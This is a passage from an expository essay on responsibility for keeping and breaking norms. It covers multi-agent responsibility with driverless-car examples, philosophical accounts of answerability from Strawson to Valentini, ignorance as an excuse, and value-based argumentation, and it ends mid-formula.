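# Responsibility for Keeping and Breaking Norms: The Role of Values and of Differences in Preferences

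## What does it mean to be responsible for keeping a norm?

Normative responsibility is responsibility for keeping or breaking a norm, rather than for causing an outcome. A norm is a rule that requires, permits or forbids some conduct or outcome and that an agent can break, such as a speed limit or the custom of queueing. The topic belongs to moral philosophy and the philosophy of law. Computer scientists have also studied it since the 1990s, because they build systems in which many software agents need rules to coordinate their actions.

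Whether a driver broke a rule is a separate question from whether she harmed anyone, so judging a rule-breaker takes more than tracing causes. It also matters what she could have done instead, what she knew, what she wanted and what the rule is for. A rule usually serves some value, which is something people think is worth promoting or respecting, such as safety or fairness. Values can justify a norm or count against it. What the driver wanted depends on her preferences, meaning how she ranks outcomes or actions. Everyone else the rule concerns has preferences too, and how these vary across the group may affect whether the rule binds anyone at all.

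### Two cars and a pedestrian

*Different Forms of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2021) uses a traffic example to distinguish what "responsible" can mean. A multi-agent system is a set of agents, human or artificial, whose actions jointly determine what happens. In the example, two driverless cars, one red and one blue, reach an intersection at the same time. Each can go forward or stop. They crash if both go forward, but both get across if one waits. The paper treats each car as an agent, something that can choose between actions and hold information, and leaves aside whether it deserves anything in the way a person might.

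*Forward-looking* responsibility depends on the power to bring something about. Before either car moves, the pair is forward-looking responsible for safe passage, because together the cars can make sure that both get across safely. Neither can do this alone, since red can rule out a crash by stopping but cannot make blue drive on when the way is clear. *Backward-looking* responsibility depends on the power to have prevented what happened. If the cars crash, each is backward-looking responsible for the crash, because either could have prevented it by stopping, whatever the other did.

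Dastani and Yazdanpanah (2022), in *Responsibility of AI Systems*, credit the distinction to the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. In ordinary speech, "responsible" has both a forward-looking and a backward-looking sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of a parent who is responsible for caring for his child and an employee who is responsible for doing her job, which are duties, while "who was responsible?" after an accident asks about fault. The computer scientists' forward-looking notion is weaker than the everyday one. Red and blue are responsible for safe passage only in the sense that they could secure it, and nothing so far implies that they ought to.

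The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to distinguish four senses of responsibility. *Hart on Responsibility* lists them as role-responsibility (the captain's charge of his ship), causal responsibility (what caused the loss of the ship), liability-responsibility (whether the law may punish him or make him pay) and capacity-responsibility (whether he has the mental abilities needed to answer for his conduct). Role-responsibility covers the duties that come with a role, while norms that carry a penalty involve liability-responsibility.

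The second version of the traffic scene adds a third car, which is green, and two pedestrians, Alice and Bob. An established norm forbids vehicles from hitting pedestrians, with a sanction of $100,000. The blue car must collect a passenger on the far side by a deadline, and waiting for Alice would make it late. The norm protects a value, safety, but conflicts with a preference for arriving on time. Yazdanpanah and colleagues want safety to hold regardless of the deadline, so they use the sanction to give an agent that would rather be punctual a reason to wait.

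### Four forms of responsibility

From these scenes the paper builds up four forms of responsibility, each with its own requirements.

| Form | What it requires | At the intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | The ability to bring an outcome about or, in retrospect, to have prevented it | Red and blue crash, and either could have stopped |
| Blameworthiness | The ability to have prevented the outcome, and knowledge of how | Red had enough information to see that stopping would avoid the crash |
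| Task accountability | Ability, knowledge and an assigned task left undone | Green misses a delivery deadline that it could have met |
| Sanctionability | Ability, knowledge and a violated norm with a known sanction | Blue hits Alice although it could have waited |

Blameworthiness requires knowledge as well as responsibility. If red misjudges blue's speed and so cannot tell that going forward will end in a crash, red is responsible but perhaps not blameworthy. *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by much the same group, uses the example of a child who plays with a pistol and kills her father. She is responsible for his death but may not have known what a pistol can do. An agent's knowledge need not be complete for it to be blameworthy, but it must know a course of action that works in every situation it cannot tell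 apart from the real one. In the worked version of the two-car case, neither car can tell whether the other has already started to move, but stopping avoids the crash either way, so both cars are blameworthy.

The paper calls the third form, task accountability, simply "accountability". Many philosophers use that word more broadly, for being open to other people's demand for a justification, which is better called answerability. Task accountability is narrower and depends on how somebody allocated the work. An agent can be accountable under one allocation procedure and not under another, since a sensible allocator checks whether the agent can do the task with the time and resources it has. An agent that delegates its task keeps some accountability for it, and may have to answer for choosing an unsuitable delegate.

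Sanctionability is the form of responsibility that concerns norms directly, and the 2021 paper explains it in two ways that do not quite match. At first, an agent is sanctionable if it violated a norm it could have complied with. Later, it must be "blameworthy for violating a norm", which also depends on what it knew. The paper's comparison of the four forms agrees with the later wording. Suppose a building hides Alice from blue's sensors, as in a variant of the scene by Dastani and Yazdanpanah. Blue is sanctionable on the earlier wording if it could have stopped, but may not be on the later one, because it had no information that going on would hurt anyone. The later wording is more defensible for heavy penalties. The earlier one resembles strict liability, under which the law penalises some minor offences regardless of what the offender knew.

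Responsibility also depends on how the norm is phrased. Suppose the green vehicle hits Alice, and the blue one would have hit her if green had not got there first. Yazdanpanah and colleagues conclude that blue and green are sanctionable as a group, since they could have kept Alice from being hit only by acting together. This follows if the norm concerns an outcome, that no vehicle hits Alice. But if the norm applies to each vehicle's own conduct ("do not hit pedestrians"), green could have kept it alone by stopping, and blue has not broken it. Most traffic rules and most moral prohibitions apply to individual conduct in this way. How to divide a group's responsibility among its members is a separate problem, and philosophers speak of a responsibility void when a group seems responsible but none of its members does.

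### A reasonable opportunity to do otherwise

For the ability condition in sanctionability, Yazdanpanah and colleagues turn to two philosophers, Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees. Braham and Van Hees (2012), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call it the "avoidance potential". The idea behind it is that holding someone responsible implies a reasonable demand that they should have acted otherwise. In a draft under the same title, Braham and van Hees (2009) state three conditions, which are jointly necessary and sufficient for an agent's moral responsibility for an outcome:

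- the agent's conduct came from an autonomous choice;
- that conduct was a causal factor for the outcome;
- the agent had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

The agency condition requires only that the agent be able to reflect on its beliefs and desires, choose what seems advantageous to it and reason from means to ends. Someone who gives in to a threat still meets this condition, so if the threat excuses them, it is because the opportunity condition is not met.

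The draft relies on the NESS test from legal theory to determine causation. Under this test, an action is a causal factor if it is a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Suppose three walkers find a jogger under a fallen tree and lift the trunk together, though two would have been enough. No single walker's help was necessary for the rescue, but each walker belongs to a pair that would have sufficed and that would have failed without that walker, so all three contributed causally.

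The opportunity condition is where the draft adds most. Write $s_i$ for what agent $i$ did and $A$ for the state of affairs in question. The avoidance potential $\rho_i(s_i, A)$ is the number of feasible combinations of other people's actions in which $i$, by doing $s_i$, would *not* be a causal factor for $A$. The agent is then responsible for $A$ if $s_i$ was a causal factor and some eligible alternative $s_i'$ would have done better:

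$$\rho_i(s_i', A) > \rho_i(s_i, A)$$

A combination of other people's actions is feasible if rational people with their preferences might choose it. What an agent can be responsible for therefore depends partly on other people's preferences. An alternative is eligible if one can reasonably demand it of the agent.

Two snipers fire at the same moment, and each shot is fatal. Sniper 2 will shoot whatever happens, so only one combination is feasible, and the victim dies regardless of what Sniper 1 does. Sniper 1 is still responsible. His avoidance potential is 0 if he shoots and 1 if he holds fire, because by holding fire he would have had no part in the death. Braham and van Hees stress that the measure concerns avoiding a causal contribution to the outcome, and that the agent need not have been able to change the outcome itself.

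Another of the draft's examples is hard to reconcile with this. Joan would like to go to a wedding with two friends. One prefers a Bob Dylan concert; the other will come only if all three go, and otherwise wants to see a film. Joan goes to the cinema with her. Braham and van Hees hold that Joan is responsible for missing the wedding herself but not for the fact that the three were not there together, since her friends' preferences made that impossible. By their own formula, however, Joan seems to be in the same position as Sniper 1. If she had gone to the wedding alone, the friend at the concert would have been enough to keep the three apart, and Joan would not have been a cause. Yet being unable to change the outcome excuses Joan and not Sniper 1. The sniper example is the better guide to prohibitions on conduct, because a person can keep the rule against killing even when the victim is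 doomed. By the same reasoning, green is responsible, because it could have avoided hitting Alice even if blue was about to hit her.

An alternative is eligible only if one can reasonably ask the agent to choose it. A carjacker threatens to kill a driver unless he hands over the car, and mentions that he wants it for a bank robbery. The driver could refuse and so keep out of the robbery, but he would risk his life, and nobody can reasonably ask that of him. Braham and van Hees also contrast a Sunday pleasure ride in a fuel-hungry car with the same trip to take a woman in labour to hospital. The distance and emissions are the same, but asking the driver to stay at home is more reasonable in the first case. The draft deliberately offers no theory of eligibility and takes the eligible alternatives from whatever moral view one brings to the case. One therefore makes many of the moral judgements,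 including any weighing of values, before applying the formula. Yazdanpanah and colleagues explain sanctionability without the qualifier "reasonable" and ask only whether the agent was able to comply. Taken literally, their test would not excuse a person who could have kept a norm only by dying.

The other two conditions also have critics. Beckers (2019), in *Formalizing the Causal Conditions for Moral Responsibility*, keeps the three-part structure but argues that game theory is the wrong tool for the causal part. If one sniper is slightly faster, the other's bullet hits a man who is already dead. A game represents only who chose to shoot and who died, so on Beckers's reading both snipers count as causes. Beckers instead uses a causal model that traces each bullet's path, in which only the faster sniper is a cause. He also restates the opportunity condition to require that the agent believed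 some alternative was less likely to cause the outcome. That change brings the account closer to blameworthiness in the 2021 sense. The 2009 draft assumed that everybody knows which actions lead to which outcomes and is uncertain only about what the others will do.

An older dispute is about whether responsibility requires alternatives at all. In the cases Harry Frankfurt made famous in 1969, a hidden bystander would have forced the same result if the agent had decided differently, yet most readers hold the agent responsible. Van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, still defends a modest version of the requirement, that there must have been *some* occasion on which the person could have acted otherwise. Hart's captain could meet this requirement even if he was too drunk to steer when the ship went down, as long as he could have stayed sober.

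### The distribution of preferences

In the 2021 paper, Yazdanpanah and colleagues pair each kind of requirement with the distribution of something that varies across a group: strategic ability with power, knowledge-based ability with knowledge, tasks with obligations, and norms and values with preferences.

The paper develops three of these pairings. Power is unevenly distributed in the two-car case, where the cars can secure safe passage together but neither can do so alone. For knowledge, the paper distinguishes between groups whose members each know a way to avoid the harm, groups whose members also know that the others know it, and groups that could find the way only by pooling what each member knows. Cars from a single manufacturer can probably share data, so it might be fair to blame them based on their pooled knowledge, but that standard could be too strict for a random mix of vehicles.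 Obligations depend on who assigned which task to whom.

The pairing with preferences gets no such treatment. It appears in the introduction, and preferences return later only as part of open problems. One problem is how to tell whether a mixed team of humans and machines broke a norm on purpose, which would require finding out what its members wanted. Another is how large penalties should be. A sanction that deters an agent today may fail once the agent's preferences change, so a system would have to recalculate penalties as it runs, using the current norms, preferences and state of affairs. Dastani and Yazdanpanah, writing a year later, list agents' motives and their stance towards norms among the things that existing models need further work to capture.

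In both uses, the norm is already in place, and preferences only help to explain or predict how agents respond to it. The paper does not address the prior question of whether what people want contributes to a norm's authority, or what a *distribution* of preferences adds to a list of individual wishes. A street where everyone mildly favours a low speed limit could have the same average preference as one where half the residents desperately want the limit and the other half oppose it. It is not at all obvious that a driver who speeds wrongs the residents of both streets in the same way.

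### Breaking a norm and deserving blame

When people discuss responsibility for norms, they often confuse whether someone broke a norm that was in force with whether that person deserves moral blame for breaking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes the second question as whether the person has the right relation to their actions for others to hold them accountable.

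A person can violate a norm without deserving blame. Hart, in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, observes that advanced legal systems make liability to punishment, at least for serious crimes, depend on the offender's state of mind. Someone who was unconscious, or mistaken about what their movements would cause, is not liable for what would otherwise be a punishable act, though the norm still applies. Dastani and Yazdanpanah describe a similar case involving a car. Its brakes had failed and there were barriers on both sides of the road, so its control software had no way to avoid a pedestrian.

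Agents can also be blameworthy for conduct that no established norm forbids. Yazdanpanah and colleagues, for example, call red and blue blameworthy for their crash but not sanctionable, because the first scene contains no norm against crashing. And an agent can violate a norm without causing harm. The slower sniper in Beckers's example did not cause the death, but he broke the rule against shooting people, and Beckers counts him blameworthy for the attempt.

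An agent is sanctionable if it is blameworthy for violating a norm, but "blameworthy" here requires only that the agent could have avoided the violation and knew how. Someone who knowingly breaks a bad rule for a good reason meets this definition. Calling an agent sanctionable therefore means that a penalty applies under the rules, and leaves open whether the agent deserves it. Researchers in this field know of this gap. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), a Schloss Dagstuhl seminar on norms and responsibility, started from the premise that autonomous systems may violate norms and face sanctions for it, and its working group on ethics treated values as an additional layer for judging how acceptable it is to violate a given norm. The four forms of responsibility don't include such a judgment, so they don't distinguish between two drivers who knowingly run a red light, one to get home sooner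 and the other to let an ambulance through.

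## Why does a norm make anyone answerable for breaking it?

When a man pushes into a queue, the people behind him may demand an explanation, and most would think he owes them one. He is answerable to them, and this involves more than being liable to a penalty, since an official can fine a driver even when neither thinks the driver owes anyone a justification.

Philosophers disagree about where answerability comes from. Some trace it to emotions such as resentment, some to moral obligation or to people's authority over one another, and others to what norms are for or to the good that blame does. All these accounts can explain the queue example. They differ more over an unjust rule that nearly everyone enforces.

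### Resentment and the demand for regard

Most later accounts start from "Freedom and Resentment", a 1962 essay by the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson. He wanted to know whether people would still be responsible for their actions if it turned out that earlier causes determine everything they do. He started with how people feel when others treat them well or badly, rather than with punishment. If a man treads on someone's hand while trying to help her, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but she will resent only the contempt. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude and similar responses to another person's good or ill will *reactive attitudes*.

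These attitudes go with a demand that people show one another a reasonable degree of goodwill. People feel resentment when someone seems to have disregarded this demand, indignation when the victim is somebody else, and guilt when they disregarded it themselves. Strawson holds that making the demand simply is being prone to these feelings. To hold someone responsible is therefore to be disposed to resentment or indignation if they flout the demand, and nobody has to settle first whether the universe is deterministic.

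The account also explains why some pleas work. "He didn't know" and "he was pushed" leave the demand in place but show that he may have caused the injury without violating it. "He's only a child" instead gives people a reason to stop making the full demand of him. They then take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, and think about how to manage or train him instead of resenting him. Philosophers usually call the first two pleas excuses and the third an exemption.

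On this view, breaking a norm matters mainly as evidence of disregard. The people in the queue resent the man because he seems to think their time counts for less than his. This fits many everyday cases. But a touchy neighbour may resent someone for not admiring his car, and his tendency to feel resentment doesn't show that anyone owed him admiration. Strawson describes what holding people responsible involves much more fully than he explains when others are entitled to hold them responsible.

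### Obligation and authority

R. Jay Wallace tries to close this gap in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994) by narrowing the reactive attitudes to resentment, indignation and guilt, the feelings that respond to a breached obligation. For Wallace, we hold someone to an obligation when we either feel one of these if they breach it or believe that such a feeling would be appropriate. A forgiving friend can therefore hold someone responsible without feeling resentment.

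In the moral case, the person doing the blaming accepts the obligations and can support them with reasons. The touchy neighbour has to say what obligation the other person breached, and he probably can't. Wallace distinguishes *holding* someone responsible from their *being* responsible. A person is responsible if it would be fair to hold them responsible, which requires that they can understand moral reasons and control their actions in light of those reasons.

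Accepting an obligation does not by itself explain who has a complaint when someone breaches it. A passer-by and the person at the back of a queue may both believe that nobody should push in, but the person at the back has a complaint that the passer-by lacks. Stephen Darwall addresses this in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) with the example of a man standing on a woman's foot. Her pain gives him a reason to move, and anyone could point that out. But she can also *demand* that he move, which gives him a further reason that depends on her authority to make the demand.

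Darwall argues that obligation, authority and answerability each imply the others. In his view, to be obligated is to be answerable to someone with the authority to demand compliance, and facts about pain or benefit cannot create that authority. For moral obligations, he holds that everyone has this authority as a member of the moral community, including wrongdoers, who exercise it over themselves when they feel guilty. Because he says the authority cannot be derived from anything outside these three concepts, he has limited means of persuading sceptics who doubt that it exists.

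### Answerability as the function of norms

Four philosophers who worked together at the Australian National University, Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood, begin from norms instead of from blame. Gaus (2014), in a review of their book *Explaining Norms*, sets out their definition. A principle is a norm in a group if and only if:

- a significant proportion of the group have normative attitudes that correspond to the principle, such as believing that people must follow it or being disposed to blame those who don't;
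- a significant proportion of the group know that a significant proportion have such attitudes.

Neither condition is about what people actually do. Southwood and Eriksson (2011), in *Norms and Conventions*, use this to distinguish norms from conventions, which are regularities that solve coordination problems, such as driving on the left because everyone else does. If drivers stop doing it, the convention is gone. By contrast, a norm can exist even if nobody keeps it, as in their imagined case of Moldovans who all disapprove of urinating in public swimming pools but all secretly do it, each thinking that the others refrain.

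People don't have to want to comply with a norm for it to exist. Australians could have a norm against going naked on the beach even if every one of them would prefer to go naked. Cristina Bicchieri, by contrast, defines social norms partly by people's preference for complying when enough others do.

Southwood and Eriksson argue that the core function of norms is to make people accountable to one another, so norms can be useful even if they need neither compliance nor a wish to comply. A norm creates a "generally recognised right or entitlement to demand and expect things". People have reason to want this because their interests often clash and they can't rely on each other's consideration. Someone will be tempted, for example, to dump litter on a neighbour's lawn or leave dirty cups in the office kitchen. So each person gives up some authority over their own conduct, provided the others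 do too.

The example of a parent and child helps to explain why answerability can't depend on desire. Suppose a child accepts a parent's commands as legitimate, but only because the parent never commands anything the child wasn't going to do anyway. Southwood and Eriksson deny that this parent can hold the child to account, since a demand has to be something one could fail to meet.

Gaus is unsure which part of the definition produces accountability. He disapproves of eating sushi but doesn't hold sushi-eaters answerable to him, so a society of people who shared his attitude would seem to satisfy the definition without anyone becoming answerable. The objection works against the definition as stated, because mere beliefs can count as normative attitudes. Southwood and Eriksson require more, writing that people who accept a principle thereby accept others' right to expect compliance. Adding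 this to the definition would exclude the sushi case, but norms would then create answerability by definition, and their function would explain less than it first seemed to.

A norm can also be in force when nobody complains. Hart's account of social rules rests on "acceptance", a standing disposition to treat a pattern of conduct as a guide and as a standard for criticism. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2025) observe that Hart's *The Concept of Law* originally gave the impression that actual criticism was partly what made a rule exist. But the disposition is enough to make someone answerable. A man who pushes into a queue of very shy people still owes them an explanation, even though none of them will ask for it.

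### How far moral and social norms overlap

Strawson, Wallace and Darwall are mainly concerned with moral demands, while the Australian group also discusses etiquette, so whether their accounts compete depends on how much moral and social norms differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* traces much of the philosophical interest in this question to the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel. In experiments following his approach, people tended to judge moral violations, such as hitting, to be serious and wrong whatever the authorities permit. They tended to see breaches of convention, such as wearing the wrong clothes to school, as wrong only where local rules forbid them.

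Brennan and his co-authors distinguish moral norms from social norms by how people justify them. Oxford dons think that one must pass the port to the left partly because dons do pass it to the left, so the norm is social. Canadians think that one must not murder one's parents, but not because Canadians generally refrain from it, so that norm is moral. By this test, a norm cannot be both moral and social for the same person, since the person's justification either appeals to a practice or does not.

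Gaus thinks this separates moral norms from social practices too sharply. Someone may oppose slavery whatever others think, but also believe that justice requires respecting property only where enough others do so. The second obligation depends on a social practice and still seems moral. Gaus also finds it odd that, as the authors accept, people who hold a moral norm cannot coherently *follow* it. On their account, following a norm means acting on the ground that a norm requires it, and these people's reasons must be independent of any norm. Their test seems better suited to classifying a person's reasons than to sorting rules into two kinds, since one person may object to queue-jumping because it is unfair and another because it is not done here.

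In *Moral Accountability and Social Norms* (2018), Chad Van Schoelandt argues that resentment is fitting only when people can reasonably expect one another to recognise the demand that was violated. They often can't expect this for moral principles that are supposed to hold independently of any practice, because people disagree deeply about them. A shared social norm makes that expectation reasonable. If he is right, the part of morality that concerns mutual accountability is social, although other parts need not be.

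The argument depends heavily on what "reasonably expect" means. If it means "predict", the argument implies that enslaved people cannot fittingly resent owners who have never doubted that slavery is right, and that is hard to believe. If it means "be entitled to", their resentment may well be fitting, but it no longer seems to require a shared norm. The argument is more convincing for matters that reasonable people settle differently, such as how much noise a neighbour must tolerate, than for grave wrongs.

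### Blame as a way of improving agents

In *Building Better Beings* (2013), Manuel Vargas instead justifies the practice of praising and blaming as a whole, arguing that it helps to cultivate agents who notice moral considerations and act on them. A child who is often asked "how would you feel if she did that to you?" may begin to ask it without prompting, and adults continue to depend on one another's reactions. On this view, someone is a responsible agent if, in the circumstances, they can recognise the relevant moral considerations and govern themselves by them. They deserve blame if they fail to do so in a way that norms of blame aimed at cultivating such agents would condemn.

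Darwall holds that good consequences are the wrong kind of reason for punishing people or holding them responsible, an objection he calls "Strawson's Point". A large reward for believing that the earth is flat would make the belief useful but would not be evidence for it. Similarly, blaming an innocent man might calm a crowd, but this would have no bearing on whether he did anything wrong.

It is less clear whether Strawson would have agreed. He complained that people who defend punishment only by its usefulness leave out something vital. But he also wrote that if people could choose whether to keep their reactive attitudes at all, they could choose rationally only by weighing the gains and losses to human life. *"Freedom and Resentment" and Consequentialism* argues that Strawson held the thesis only with qualifications, and that his account could be useful to consequentialists, who judge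 practices by their results. McGeer (2014) goes further and counts consequentialism as one of three mutually supporting parts of Strawson's case, along with his resistance to metaphysics and his emphasis on everyday practice.

Vargas can accept much of Darwall's objection because his justification applies to the practice of blaming and not to each act of blame. A football referee should award a penalty because a player committed a foul, not to make the match more exciting, even though the rule-makers may have introduced penalties to improve the game. This distinction between the practice and its individual acts is harder to maintain if people find out that occasionally blaming the innocent would improve everyone's character. Vargas would then have to show that such a practice couldn't produce agents who respond to *moral* considerations, which seems plausible but needs argument.

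### An unjust norm that nearly everyone enforces

Valentini (2024), in *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?*, points out that a slave society publicly accepts the rules of slavery even though those rules are not morally valid. Suppose one of these rules requires anyone who meets a runaway to hand him over, and a woman hides one in her barn. She knows the rule, could easily have kept it and understands the penalty. Her neighbours are sincerely outraged.

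She has broken a norm that was in force. On the Australian group's account she is also answerable in one sense, because her neighbours have a *recognised* right to demand compliance. Southwood and Eriksson accept this consequence. They write that there are plenty of "horrendous norms", including norms between masters and slaves, and compare norms to knives, which can kill people as well as cut bread. But recognising the neighbours' right doesn't make it genuine, so the account leaves open whether she is blameworthy.

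Strawson's account has more trouble. The neighbours are disposed to indignation, so they do hold her responsible. Strawson takes moral indignation to rest on a demand for goodwill towards everyone, so one could object that she showed more regard for others than they did. But he adds that people think of it this way *now*, and the neighbours may feel indignation only on behalf of owners. He can describe their practice and their critics' practice equally well, but he gives little guidance on who is right about her.

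Wallace can say that the neighbours hold her to an obligation they accept, but that it would be unfair to blame her because she breached no obligation that anyone could justify. Darwall reaches the same verdict by denying that the neighbours have the authority they claim. He also argues that a person who makes a moral demand, rather than a mere threat, already treats the other as a free and rational agent with equal standing. A demand to return the runaway as property denies him that standing. The runaway, however, does have the authority to demand that she help him, or at least not betray him.

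On Vargas's account, blaming the woman would make people *worse* at responding to moral considerations, which is a reason to reform the neighbours' habits of blame. But this reason depends on Vargas having some independent idea of what the moral considerations are.

The most defensible answer is that she is responsible for a violation and open to sanction, but not blameworthy. That verdict requires a moral standard independent of the norm, and Wallace, Darwall and Vargas each supply one in a different way. An account based only on people's attitudes can explain why the neighbours demand an answer from her, but cannot show that she owes them one.

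### Do social norms only fill in moral demands?

Someone might reply that social norms have no authority of their own. Morality makes general demands, such as not endangering people and treating them with respect, and local norms specify what those demands require in a particular place. In Britain, for example, not endangering people requires driving on the left. On this view, the woman owes her neighbours nothing, because the rule about runaways doesn't specify any general moral demand.

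Valentini calls a closely related position the deflationary view. On that view, norms only change the facts to which general moral principles apply. She considers three principles: not exposing others to a risk of harm, honouring their legitimate expectations and not free-riding on their cooperation. These principles explain much of the obligation to follow traffic rules, tip waiters and pay taxes. But they give no reason to stop at a red light on an empty road, or to tip a waiter who knows that this customer never tips, even though the norms still require both.

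A deflationist could say that nobody has a moral obligation in those cases, but Valentini's best counterexample is harder to dismiss. A camper leaves her kitchen utensils outside her tent and goes away for the day. Someone else uses one of her pots to cook lunch, washes it and puts it back. He has harmed nobody, but he seems to have wronged her by not asking. If property rights are conventional, as Valentini thinks plausible, then the norm itself seems to be why using her pot without asking wrongs her.

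Her own explanation is that norms express people's commitments, which others ought to respect if the commitments are authentic and morally permissible and if respecting them isn't too burdensome. Other considerations can outweigh this obligation. For example, she would feel obligated to take off her shoes in a Hindu temple, even if they were new and perfectly clean, out of respect for the worshippers' convictions. The rule about runaways doesn't meet the condition of moral permissibility. *Respect for persons and the moral force of socially constructed norms* likewise requires that the norms not conflict with morality.

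Nieswandt (2024), in *Must I Honor Your Convictions?*, doubts that people have a fundamental duty to honour others' convictions, and that Valentini has given informative conditions for it. Adams objects to the search for a general moral obligation behind every social one. Following Bernard Williams, he argues that people who search for one treat all real "oughts" as moral. They overlook the possibility that someone who jumps a queue in England has gone wrong by the standards of queuing, and that no deeper principle is needed to explain it. This seems right about many small rules. A don who passes the port to the right has made a mistake, but it seems absurd to call that a moral wrong.

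The idea that norms specify moral demands also fails in unjust societies. Suppose that in some village a woman shows respect for her husband by walking behind him. A woman who walks beside her husband may really come across as insulting, because the local code determines what people take as an insult. If morality demands respect and local norms specify what respect is, she seems to owe it to her husband to walk behind him. To avoid this conclusion, we must first exclude unjust codes, and we can't use the local norms to judge which codes those are. The idea therefore works well for norms such as driving on the left or queuing, where several arrangements would be fair, but much less well where people dispute the norm itself.

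### When ignorance of a norm excuses

The woman with the barn knowingly broke the rule. Her neighbour follows it by handing over the next runaway, and he sincerely believes that he is doing right. If ignorance is an excuse, he may not be blameworthy either, even though he does something terrible.

Not knowing that a group has a norm is different from not knowing that something is wrong. A visitor who keeps her shoes on in a temple has broken the norm, but once the worshippers learn that nobody told her, they have little reason to resent her, because her ignorance shows that she meant no disrespect. Her ignorance would excuse her less if she had walked past a large notice without reading it.

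Courts are usually stricter and do not accept ignorance of the law as an excuse. That is reasonable for crimes such as assault, which anyone can tell are wrong, but less so for obscure regulations. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the US Supreme Court overturned a woman's conviction for failing to register with the Los Angeles police as a convicted felon, because nothing showed that she knew of the duty or was likely to have known of it.

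Ignorance of what is morally wrong is a more controversial excuse. In a 1987 paper, "Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility", Susan Wolf describes JoJo, who was raised by his father, a sadistic dictator, to be like him. As an adult, JoJo has people imprisoned and tortured on a whim, and he fully endorses his desire to do so. Wolf doubts that he is responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to see that his values are wrong. She thinks responsibility requires a kind of sanity that includes a basic ability to recognise right and wrong. She applies the same view, with less confidence, to slave owners of the 1850s, if they really could not help being mistaken.

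In papers from 2003 and 2004, Gideon Rosen argues for a wider excuse that doesn't require the person to have been *unable* to know better. His argument runs as follows.

1. A person who does wrong out of ignorance is blameworthy for it only if he is blameworthy for being ignorant.
2. He is blameworthy for being ignorant only if this resulted from some earlier failure, such as not asking or not reflecting, for which he was blameworthy.
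3. Either he knew at the time that this earlier failure was wrong, or he did not. If he did not, the argument returns to step 1.

The chain can end in blame only if, at some point, he knowingly did what he believed he should not do, all things considered. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will. Other people can't easily tell whether someone acted from weakness of will or had persuaded himself that what he did was fine, and Rosen concludes that people are seldom in a position to blame anyone with confidence. One of his examples is a slaveholder in the ancient Near East, where everyone took slavery for granted and seeing that it was wrong would have required exceptional moral insight.

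Critics reply that people can be culpable for their ignorance even if they never knowingly did wrong. In a 1994 paper on culture and responsibility, Michele Moody-Adams argues that apparent cultural blindness is often *affected ignorance*, in which people avoid learning what they could and should know. The neighbour could have asked the runaway why he ran. Slaveholders generally came face to face with people who objected to slavery, and had to make some effort to ignore them.

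In 2008, William FitzPatrick attacked the second and third steps together. He argued that a person is culpable for his ignorance if it was reasonable to expect him to overcome it, given his abilities and opportunities, and he failed to do so because of vices such as arrogance or laziness. A man may be dismissive without ever having realized it. Rosen could answer that it is unfair to expect someone to correct a fault he doesn't know he has. But people often expect this of each other. A manager who never listens to junior staff can't excuse himself by saying he thought he was a good listener.

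Strawson's account suggests a further reply. If resentment responds to a lack of regard, the neighbour's sincere belief that the runaway is somebody's property does not show that the neighbour had proper regard for him, and the belief is part of what the runaway resents.

In Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, Huck helps Jim escape slavery although he believes that this is wicked and that he will go to hell for it. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck deserves credit because he responds to Jim as a person, whatever he believes about the rules. If Huck's mistaken belief does not make him blameworthy, then a slaveholder may still be blameworthy even if he believes slavery is right.

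These replies to Rosen are strong where evidence was available and people had a motive to ignore it, as in the American South of the 1850s, where abolitionists were publishing and escaped slaves were telling their stories. They are weaker for JoJo as a boy, or for someone in a society where no dissent reached him, because he may have had no reasonable way to find out. The neighbour's excuse therefore depends more on whether he had a fair chance to see what was wrong with the norm than on how many people around him enforced it.

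## When do values justify breaking a norm?

The rule about returning runaways was unjust in every case, so the woman who hid one would have had good reason to break it at any time. Often, though, people have good reason to break a norm that is otherwise worth keeping. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, discuss Hart's example of a rule that keeps vehicles out of a park. The rule exists to protect the people who use the park, but keeping it would endanger one of them who has a heart attack and needs an ambulance.

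Values explain why a group has a norm. *Responsible Autonomy* (Dignum, 2017) describes a hierarchy in which designers turn an abstract value into norms and then turn the norms into detailed requirements. But a value can also give someone a reason to break a norm, either because following it would defeat its purpose, as in the park, or because something else matters more. A man who trespasses to pull a child out of a pond breaks a rule that still protects the owner's privacy, but the child's life is more important.

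Reasons of this kind are *justifications*. Unlike someone who has only an excuse, someone with a justification did the right thing in the circumstances, even though it broke a norm.

Bollards could enforce the park's rule, but they would also stop the ambulance. The rule could include exceptions, but nobody can foresee every case. Bench-Capon and Modgil conclude that software agents acting in the real world need to reason about the values behind their norms. They draw on the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought that wise people think deeply about a moral question and then keep the answer as a simple principle, so they needn't think as hard next time. People have to go back to the values when a case is different enough.

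### How values decide between arguments

Bench-Capon and Modgil use *value-based argumentation*, a method for choosing between actions by comparing the values used to argue for them. An agent starts with a model of the possible states of its situation and the moves between them. Each move combines the actions of everyone involved, since the result of pulling out into the road, for example, depends on what the oncoming driver does. Labels on each move show whether it promotes, demotes or does not affect each value.

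An agent has an argument for doing its part in a move that promotes a value, and an argument against doing its part in a move that demotes one. It then works out what state it is in and what the other agents will probably do. Finally, it compares the arguments, which attack each other when they support incompatible actions.

Whether an attack succeeds depends on the *audience*, which here means an ordering of values. The term comes from the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who held that whether people accept an argument depends on whom it addresses. Write $v(a)$ for the value that argument $a$ appeals to, and $\succeq_P$ for "ranks at least as high as" in the ordering of audience $P$. If $b$ attacks $a$, then $b$ defeats $a$ for that audience only when

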